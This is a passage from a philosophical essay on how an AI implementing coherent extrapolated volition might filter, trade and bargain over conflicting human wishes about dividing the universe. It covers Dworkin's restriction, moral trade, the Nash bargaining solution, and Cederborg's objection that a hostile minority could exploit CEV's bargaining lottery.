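| To have a galaxy of one's own | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it comes from envy | Counts only after a division of the galaxies | Up to 50% |
| That no mind suffer anywhere | Excluded, except as a life's work | Excluded | Counts | Counts for one's own galaxy | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| That no one settle space | Excluded, except as a life's work | Excluded | Counts, unless it comes from malice | Counts for one's own galaxy | Nearly everything |

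Dworkin's restriction removes the most demanding of these wishes, but it also removes the wish that no mind suffer, which would take little to satisfy. It keeps the wish for a private galaxy, which could mean losing half of all achievable value, and it would also keep a wish for a trillion copies of oneself. Whether a wish is about oneself has little to do with how much of the universe it would take.

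A defender could reply that owning a galaxy hardly affects a person's life. Visiting its 100 billion stars at one a year would take far longer than the present age of the universe, so most of them would be as remote to their owner as stars belonging to someone else. If she wanted only the title to the galaxy, Parfit might treat her acquisition like the change in Confucius. But if she used the stars to extend her life or enlarge her mind, her wish would clearly be about herself. Restricting human claims to personal wishes therefore saves the small-cost argument only if limited resources can satisfy those wishes.

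### What people want and what is good for them

Parfit's example is about what is good for a person, whereas Yudkowsky designed CEV to find out what people want. Parfit denies that the stranger's recovery benefits him, but he doesn't deny that he wanted it. If an AI could cure the stranger and asked Parfit whether it should, he would say yes.

Harsanyi himself insists that people want much more than their own good. He argues that parents who make great sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, and that it would be absurd to say they were really pursuing their own. A commenter on Arbital's page about CEV accepts that there may be plenty for everyone who just wants a happy, normal life. But many people also have preferences about what happens in the world, and the commenter thinks these matter most to an altruist who adds up everyone's good. These preferences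 are also almost bound to conflict, since satisfying any of them takes resources.

Designers could instead tell the AI to serve human interests and ignore any wishes that go beyond them. This aim is reasonable and fits Bostrom's phrase about "our own needs" better than his moral permissibility proposal does. It would make the small-cost argument more plausible by changing its conclusion. The AI would look after people with little moral sacrifice, but it would not always do what they wanted. For example, if a woman would gladly give up a century of her life to prevent torture in another galaxy, the AI would give her the century and not prevent the torture.

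### Distant cruelty

The restriction to personal preferences could also leave victims without protection. Suppose a man owns a galaxy and runs it on the labour of digital minds that suffer. He doesn't want to hurt them, but making them comfortable would slow them down. His wish is about what he gets, so it is personal. It involves no malice, so Harsanyi's earlier restriction allows it too. Anyone in another galaxy who objects has an external preference, and an AI that ignored such preferences would let him continue.

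In a human society, Dworkin's restriction is less dangerous because the victims' personal preferences count against the owner's. But Arbital's version of CEV would extrapolate only people who are alive now, so the minds in the galaxy would have no direct say, and human concern might be all that protected them. Dworkin's worry about double counting doesn't apply to these minds. Ben's supporters made the AI count his interest eleven times, but it would not count the digital minds' interests at all unless some human cared about them. Mirrlees's suggestion also fails here, because nobody should have to stop minding torture, even if it may be fair to expect people to stop minding what their neighbours read.

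An AI could make an exception for external preferences that aim at someone else's good. The wish that no mind suffer would then count, but so would the wishes of Ben's ten supporters, who also want something good for someone else. An exception only for wishes to prevent serious harm would exclude the supporters' wishes, but whoever wrote it would have to decide what counts as serious harm, and some conservationists would say that settling a wild galaxy does.

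### Who chooses the filter

If programmers decided which wishes to ignore, they could defeat the purpose of extrapolating anyone's will. In a thought experiment on Arbital, ancient Greeks build a CEV machine, look at the result before letting it act, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. If they corrected the result, they would impose values that the machine might have helped them outgrow. Programmers would make the same mistake if they deleted wishes about distant galaxies because those wishes seemed foolish or resource-intensive.

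Sen and Williams raise a related objection to Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences. Harsanyi presumably doesn't mean to exclude every preference that leaves someone else unsatisfied, because that would rule out ordinary competition. If he means to exclude preferences directed against other preferences, he would exclude many moral attitudes, including his own objection to envy. Sen and Williams conclude that he is making a moral judgement that no formal test can capture. They add that a utilitarian could then exclude every preference that came from a non-utilitarian outlook, on the ground that it rested on confused thinking.

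Arbital does allow one filter, as a fallback. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's wishes, then extrapolate those of the project's contributors and let them accept or reject the result as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would disregard others' wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down or follow some other agreed plan. This filter depends on how a person would treat others at any distance. It would keep a wish to protect distant minds but might remove the slave owner's wish to exploit them.

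The objection to filters is strong, but every version of CEV involves some choices by its designers, starting with whose wishes to extrapolate. The designers could leave the choice of filter to the idealised people. On reflection, many people might agree that an AI should ignore their distaste for a neighbour's way of life, but they seem less likely to want it to ignore their horror of torture.

### Wishes and rights

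A wish does not in itself oblige anyone else to fulfil it. But if I have a right to something, others owe it to me even when denying it would produce a better result overall. Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, uses this difference to separate two arguments against censorship. One is that censorship does more harm than good in the long run, and the other is that it wrongs the people censored even if the community would be better off with it. He also quotes a British government committee, chaired by Williams, which said that to accept people's distress at the mere thought of what others do as a reason for coercing those others would be "denying any substantive individual liberty at all".

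Of the four wishes, the wish to go on living is most clearly backed by a right, since most people think nobody may kill them to put their atoms to better use. A right to a galaxy is much more doubtful. In his essay on law schools, Dworkin distinguishes a right to equal treatment, such as an equal vote, from a right to treatment as an equal, which means having one's interests given the same concern as anyone else's. If one of his children were dying of a disease that only made the other uncomfortable, tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine would not show equal concern. By this standard, ten billion people could all have a right to equal concern in the division of the universe without a right to equal shares.

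A mind suffering in another galaxy may well have a right against whoever is hurting it. A person on Earth who wishes that no mind suffer there probably has no right of her own to that outcome, but she is wishing for the AI to uphold the sufferer's right. The wish that no one settle space isn't supported by another being's right unless something already lives there and would lose its home.

If humanity could claim only what such rights require, the small-cost argument would be strong. One galaxy would be more than enough to keep everyone alive, and protecting other minds might take a thousandth of the rest. But rights would not settle what the AI should do with a galaxy that nobody has a right to, and it must still either use that galaxy or leave it alone. When a town decides what to do with a disused field, residents who own none of it can reasonably say what they want there. Wishes about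 unclaimed galaxies may be more like those residents' wishes than like wishes about the colour of a neighbour's walls.

### Others who might have a say

Humans may not be the only residents of the universe. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host" of far more powerful beings, such as alien civilisations, superintelligences or the creators of a simulation we live in. They may have norms that humanity has reason to respect. Bostrom compares this to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with people who have all asked to keep the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it.

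The host's norms might let each civilisation use some of its resources for its own purposes. They might give votes to individuals, civilisations or units of energy, and Bostrom thinks humanity should not insist on whichever system it finds fairest. He expects human values to fit in fairly well because they seem resource-satiable. People would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. That is plausible for wishes about one's own life, but someone who placed equal value on each galaxy saved from suffering would be indifferent between the two.

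Even if the host exists, the comparison with the train supports only some of its claims. The other passengers have to breathe the air in the compartment, so their requests are about their own comfort. Some aliens, however, would be making requests about galaxies they could never reach. If an AI ignored human wishes of that kind, it would need a further reason to defer to alien ones. Aliens who could reach the same galaxies as humans would have a stronger case, because humans would be taking something those aliens could have used.

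Arbital gives largely the same reasons for not extrapolating the wishes of other intelligent species as it does for leaving out animals. It adds that these species aren't here to withdraw their support from the project, but that reason concerns political convenience, not whether their wishes matter.

The minds that would live in a galaxy have a better claim to a say in it than anyone who will never go there, but nobody can consult them before they exist. Their wishes also cannot settle which minds the AI should create, since poets might be glad to have been created, and hedonium would contain no unhappy minds to complain. Once minds exist, their wishes about their own lives are local, and humans in other galaxies who want them to live differently are like Sen's nosey majority. Human wishes would then have more authority over whether to fill a galaxy, and with whom, than over how its inhabitants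 should live.

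## Can rival claims on the universe be settled so that each side loses little?

If wishes about unclaimed galaxies count, people who want different things will often want the same galaxies. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe such a conflict between a majority who want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group of total utilitarians who want the greatest possible sum of well-being. In their example, the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, so both groups get a future very close to the best they could have had.

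### Why the easy case is easy

Suppose the Milky Way alone gives the majority 99 per cent of what it wants, and the last 1 per cent would take all 20 billion reachable galaxies. The utilitarians value resources linearly, so each galaxy is worth one part in 20 billion to them. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the utilitarians get the rest, the majority has 99 per cent of what it wants and the utilitarians have 99.999999995 per cent.

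The division works because the majority's wishes are resource-satiable and neither group minds what the other does. If the majority's wishes were linear too, each galaxy one group gained would lower the other's score by as much as it raised its own. Their scores would add up to 100 however they divided the galaxies, and an even split would leave each with 50.

The division also fails if the majority needs only one galaxy but cares what happens in the rest. Suppose the utilitarians fill their galaxies with hedonium. The majority would lose 60 points if hedonium filled every galaxy but its own, and proportionally less if it filled fewer. If the majority keeps only the Milky Way, it scores 39. Adding 100 million galaxies to its preserve would raise its score by only 0.3 points. To reach 93, it would have to keep hedonium out of 90 per cent of the universe.

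People who care about what others do are also easier to manipulate. Tarsney and Thomas discuss how inhabitants of the Andromeda galaxy might exploit neighbours who want to raise the universe's average well-being. For example, if the average is 8, the neighbours will not create people at 6. The Andromedans could pull the average below 6 by creating enough people at about 0, who would presumably need fewer resources than very happy people. The neighbours would then want to fill their own galaxy with people at 6. This manipulation would be much harder if there were already a huge population that neither group could affect.

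A minority might get most of the universe even if it started with very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money. People who needed only one star might sell their distant galaxies for little, though someone with even a weak desire for more copies of herself might refuse if that desire didn't fade as the number of copies grew.

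### What people with linear wishes can trade

Groups with linear wishes can still gain from trade if they value resources differently. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines one faction that wants flourishing lives and another that wants paperclips. The first needs stars to power its simulations, and the second needs planets for the iron and carbon in steel. Suppose each would get 90 per cent of its value from the resource it prefers and 10 per cent from the other. Splitting both resources equally gives each faction 50 per cent of the value it would get from owning everything, while giving the first all the stars and the second all the planets gives each 90 per cent.

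Better technology might reduce this kind of gain. The Sun contains more iron than all its planets put together, so a faction that could extract it would have less reason to buy planets.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect groups to differ over location and timing. Some may care especially about the Solar System, while others would accept a distant galaxy. Some may want resources soon, so that people alive today can enjoy them. A patient group could let an impatient one use its stars for the first million years in exchange for more stars later. If the stars lasted ten billion years, the patient group would give up only 0.01 per cent of the stars' lifetime. Groups may also accept different amounts of risk, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a galaxy. Buyers and sellers often trade because their forecasts differ, but superintelligent advice could remove that reason.

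Some people might prefer a gamble to dividing the universe. Tomasik describes someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To that person, a brain made from half the universe's matter would be only a quarter as valuable as one made from all of it. Two such people would both rather toss a coin for everything, which gives each half the full value on average, than share equally. Tomasik thinks these values are rare.

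Other people might want some of what they value in every galaxy. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies agents who live in separate parts of a vast universe and care about one another's parts. If each goal has diminishing returns in each part, the agents can gain by pursuing a mixture of goals everywhere. Suppose two groups each want their own culture in every galaxy, and the value of a galaxy to each group is the square root of the share it receives there. If each group takes half of the galaxies, each gets 50% of the value it would get from having them all. If they split every galaxy in half instead, each gets about 71%, because the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71. In Treutlein's examples, the gains are larger when value rises with the logarithm of resources, because returns then diminish faster.

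Trade can also settle some disputes about how people use their own galaxies. Suppose a faction's computations cause suffering, and painless ones would need 1 per cent more energy. Tomasik suggests that people who object to the suffering could give the faction stars and planets in return for making the change. The objectors would lose little and the faction would lose nothing. They would have to give up far more to persuade a faction that wanted the suffering itself.

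### Hybrid goods

Two groups may do better by choosing a single use of resources that both value highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a hybrid good. In their example, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, and they agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

How much each group gains depends on how well bliss and wisdom combine. The table's first row divides the galaxies evenly, and the other rows fill all of them with blissful sages. The scores are illustrative.

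| Use of the universe | Score for bliss | Score for wisdom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half pure bliss, half pure wisdom | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Blissful sages, if the two combine well | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Blissful sages, if each interferes with the other | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Blissful sages, if wisdom takes nearly all the computing power | 1 | 95 | 96 |

When both values are linear, a hybrid beats dividing the galaxies only if its two scores add up to more than 100. In the last row they don't, so the groups could instead give 5 per cent of the galaxies to pure bliss and 95 per cent to pure wisdom, which would be better for the hedonists and no worse for the others.

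MacAskill and Moorhouse think that hybrids will usually do little to satisfy linear values. If the best use of matter by each standard is very specific, a design that serves both will probably be far from the best by either. For example, a hedonist with linear values would count any computing power spent on wisdom instead of bliss as a loss. This argument relies on their conjecture that the best uses of matter are far better than nearly all others. If many different kinds of life were almost equally good, hybrids would be much easier to find.

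Groups with similar values may gain less from trading with each other than groups with very different values. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Claudia mostly cares about the environment, so either of them could make a deal with her more easily than with the other, perhaps by building shrines in protected forests.

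A hybrid can also change how much each side can demand. Tomasik imagines a faction that wants paperclips and has twice the power of one that wants staples. Without a hybrid, the paperclip faction would get two-thirds of the resources. But suppose the staple faction can design staples with paperclips inside them, so that resources spent on staples are also 30 per cent as good for making paperclips. The staple faction could then take up to 48 per cent of the resources, instead of 33 per cent, without leaving the paperclip faction worse off. How the factions split this gain depends on how they bargain.

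### A dispute over wild nature

Tomasik's main example is a dispute between deep ecologists, who want to preserve Earth's ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. In it, they race to build the first AI that can impose its maker's values on the reachable universe. Each side scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so if they are evenly matched, each has an expected score of 50.

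A compromise could give each side about 60 for certain. The welfarists would remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some members of every species, and might add lifelike robots or simulated wildlife that doesn't suffer. Both sides gain because the welfarists mainly care about the number of suffering animals, while the ecologists care more about diversity and large, majestic species.

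Many compromises would improve on the race, so the two sides still need a way to choose one. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. To illustrate it, Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists score *w*, the ecologists can score at most

*e* = 100 − *w*²/100

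If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, the scores without a deal are 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists. The product of the gains is largest at about *e* = 88 and *w* = 34, where the ecologists gain 8 and the welfarists gain 14. If the sides are evenly matched, the largest product on the same curve is at about *e* = 63 and *w* = 61.

The stronger side gets more because it would do better without a deal. Tomasik dislikes the principle that might makes right but sees no way to avoid it in bargaining. The wild animals have no power in this example, so their suffering affects the outcome only through the welfarists.

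The compromise also depends on what the ecologists want. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, who thinks that respecting nature includes respecting painful killings that sustain life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has written that he is glad predators live in his woods even if he never sees them, and that robots would satisfy him less. If the ecologists mainly valued the absence of human interference, a managed forest with fewer insects might be worth only 20 to them, and they would prefer a 50 per cent chance of saving everything.

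People may also refuse to put a price on nature. Tomasik notes that people offered money to give up a sacred value tend to become less willing to compromise, but may accept a concession on another sacred value. An ecologist who would not trade a forest for a thousand galaxies might therefore give up some of it if the welfarists agreed never to touch the rest.

### Slices for different values

Baum and Owe suggest a "pienary", which would divide space among several moral views. Earth and its surroundings would remain a preserve, and boundaries running outward from the preserve would cut the rest of the reachable universe into slices, like a pie. Each faction would optimise its slice by its own standard. The slices could differ in size, and Baum and Owe leave open what moral or political process should decide their sizes.

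Dividing space among factions would spare humanity from having to agree on one answer. It might also prevent a war over the cosmos, which could destroy civilisation before anyone had used any of it. Cutting space into slices that extend outward from Earth, instead of rings around it, would give every faction some nearby galaxies that it could reach early.

Baum and Owe suggest rings for a different purpose. An AI that was optimising matter as it travelled outward might discover a better method. It could then leave what it had already built in place and use the new method farther out. If it switched a tenth of the way to the edge, the old method would cover only a thousandth of the volume.

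Dividing the universe into slices would satisfy a faction with modest wants, but a faction that values every extra unit of resources equally would get no more than its share. Suppose ten factions had equal slices and only one of them held the correct moral view. If the other nine produced nothing of moral value, humanity would lose 90 per cent of the value it could have achieved. Forethought reports that MacAskill once thought the future, if humanity survived, would on average be worth less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

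A division can also leave some people worse off than no agreement, because, as Treutlein shows, two parties that cooperate may harm a third. For example, if two expansionist factions kept blocking each other's ships, most galaxies would stay wild. A peace treaty would be good for both factions but terrible for conservationists. Treutlein also shows that a compromise among everyone can be unstable, because a smaller group may do better by leaving and making its own deal.

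### Keeping a bargain between galaxies

A faction might later break a promise to stay in its slice. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Representatives sent as radio signals from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and news of their decisions would take another 55 million to get back. If the congress sent inspectors, a faction that had broken the agreement could destroy them.

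Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. Each faction could take a region, or they could all agree on one set of instructions for every probe. Common instructions would stop a faction from settling more than its share. If every galaxy contained members of all the factions, they could also watch one another without sending messages between galaxies. But all these plans need AIs to keep the same goals for billions of years while they learn and change, which Tomasik considers very hard.

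MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful because they expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible and negotiation very easy, since each person could have many AI delegates looking for good trades. Even then, what people agreed to would depend on when and how they bargained.

### Bargaining before and after people are rich

People may settle for much less of the universe while they are poor than they would demand once rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point about people who have both satiable wants and a linear one. If such people bargained now, they might be happy with a deal that met only their satiable wants. Once they were rich enough to have met those wants, only more resources for their linear want could attract them.

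A simple example shows how large the difference could be. One group gets 90 points from a long and comfortable life in the Milky Way, plus up to 10 points in proportion to its share of the other galaxies. A second group gets up to 100 points in proportion to its share of the other galaxies and wants nothing else. If they bargain early, neither has anything without a deal. Let *x* be the first group's share of the other galaxies. The Nash solution then maximises

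(90 + 10*x*) × 100(1 − *x*)

The product is largest when *x* is 0, so the first group takes only the Milky Way. If the groups wait until the first already has its comfortable life, it will keep its 90 points whether or not they reach a deal. Its gain from a deal is now only 10*x*, so the Nash solution maximises

10*x* × 100(1 − *x*)

The product is now largest when *x* is one half, so the first group takes half of the other galaxies even though its wishes have not changed.

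If the second group wanted the moral optimum, an early bargain would save half the achievable value. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people don't yet know what they would want after reflection, so they may be more willing now than later to accept a fair procedure whose result they can't predict.

But a small movement that expects to grow has reason to wait. Tomasik thinks concern for wild animals may spread, so he would not want its supporters to settle early for too little. He compares them to start-up founders deciding whether to sell. Waiting can also be a mistake. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was below that.

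### What majorities might forbid

A majority that could pass laws for the whole universe might not need to bargain. As a present-day comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most rich countries ban distributing MDMA and psychedelics, which a minority values highly but the majority does not. A majority with no interest in hedonium might likewise ban it everywhere, including in galaxies that nobody else wanted to use.

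In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose a voting rule that gives majorities a reason to compromise. They designed it for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it seems. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

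Suppose one side has 60 per cent of the votes and the other has 40 per cent. Each scores 100 if its favourite option wins and 0 if the other side's does, but a compromise would be worth 90 to both. Under ordinary majority voting, the larger side can ignore the compromise and take 100. Under a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, the larger side can expect only 60 and the smaller side only 40, so both do better by voting for the compromise.

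A real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody wanted. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest having the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates exist only in the person's imagination.

### How a hostile 1 per cent could take everything

Arbital's account of CEV suggests using a similar parliament to settle disagreements between people's idealised wishes. Every person would have a delegate, and if talks failed, each delegate would have an equal chance of becoming dictator. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this arrangement gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others.

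If people value having the universe their way at 1 and a hell at −100, a hostile 1 per cent makes the lottery worth −0.01 to everyone else. The others would give up the whole universe to avoid it. A minority with a harmless aim could demand far less. If 1 per cent wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, and everyone else considered that no better or worse than nothing, the lottery would be worth 0.99 to the others, so they would give up at most 1 per cent of the universe to avoid it.

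Even a smaller hostile group could demand a great deal:

| Share of people who want the hell | Value of the lottery to everyone else | Most they would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.899 | 10.1% of the universe |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 50.5% of the universe |
| 1% | −0.01 | The whole universe |

Cederborg's own example is worse, because the hostile group still hurts people after a deal. A few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the greatest possible punishment. The fanatics would accept a milder punishment if it were certain, and the heretics would agree to it to avoid any chance of the greatest one. If the greatest punishment were worth −1,000,000 to the heretics, a 1 per cent chance of it would make the lottery worth about −9,999 to them, so they would be better off accepting a certain punishment worth −9,000. The more terrible the punishments a superintelligence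 could devise, the worse the deal the heretics would accept.

The fanatics really would carry out the punishment if they won, so refusing to give in to threats would not solve the problem.

Giving each group its own share of the universe might not solve this either. If the hostile 1 per cent received 1 per cent of the galaxies and built their hell there, the total would again be 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 for people who cared equally about every galaxy. Preventing this would require rules about what people may do to the minds in their own share.

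In his 2023 Arbital note accepting Cederborg's objection, Yudkowsky added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Cederborg points out that removing the lottery to fix this problem would let any solid majority do whatever it liked to everyone else. If instead nobody got anything without unanimous agreement, the fanatics could no longer threaten others with a hell, but any one person could block every deal.

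Cederborg prefers to restrict which wishes the AI considers. The AI would ignore a wish about someone, say Steve, unless the wish showed concern for his well-being or Steve agreed that it should count. The fanatics' wish to punish him would then have no effect. The restriction is narrower than a ban on all wishes about other people, because the AI would still count a stranger's hope that Steve recovers from an illness.

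The rule might not protect minds that do not yet exist. In one of Cederborg's scenarios, the AI punishes each heretic by creating 10^15 minds that the heretic cares about and torturing them. The rule gives a say only to people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, which would not include these minds. The rule would protect them only if the AI treated the fanatics' wish to torture them as a wish about the heretic, or if the designers extended the rule to every mind the AI might create. The rule would also do little to limit expansive wishes, since a wish to settle or preserve an empty galaxy is not about any particular person.

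### Threats

People might threaten to hurt others to get more of the universe, even if they don't want to hurt anyone. In an example by MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

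Carrying out a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose Alice and others like her use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can, and everyone else uses the remaining 99 per cent perfectly. If bad things count as much as good ones, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, a loss of only 2 per cent. If bad things count 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Bad things might count that much more because suffering matters more than happiness, or because extreme suffering takes far fewer resources to create than the happiness that would make up for it.

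Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

Bargaining theory does not automatically remove this advantage. Treutlein discusses a version of the Nash solution in which each side first chooses what it would do if talks failed, and may choose something harmful to improve its position. The resulting bargain can leave one side worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. Measuring gains relative to what each side would do without threats avoids this, but only if all sides accept that starting point.

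Laws already forbid many kinds of blackmail and extortion, and an AI that controlled the universe could enforce such laws everywhere. But it is hard to decide what counts as a threat. Alice might say she had always planned to keep animals in poor conditions and was only offering to change her plans in exchange for something. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all groups would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented harmful threats, or that such a system would last.

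They nevertheless think preventing threats is worth a large sacrifice. Without threats, they expect trade to lead to a near-best future on most of the moral views they consider, because a small share of the universe would nearly satisfy those views. But if moral value is linear in resources, even a world without threats would probably fall far short, because people who wanted the moral optimum would still have to share the galaxies with everyone who had linear wishes for something else.
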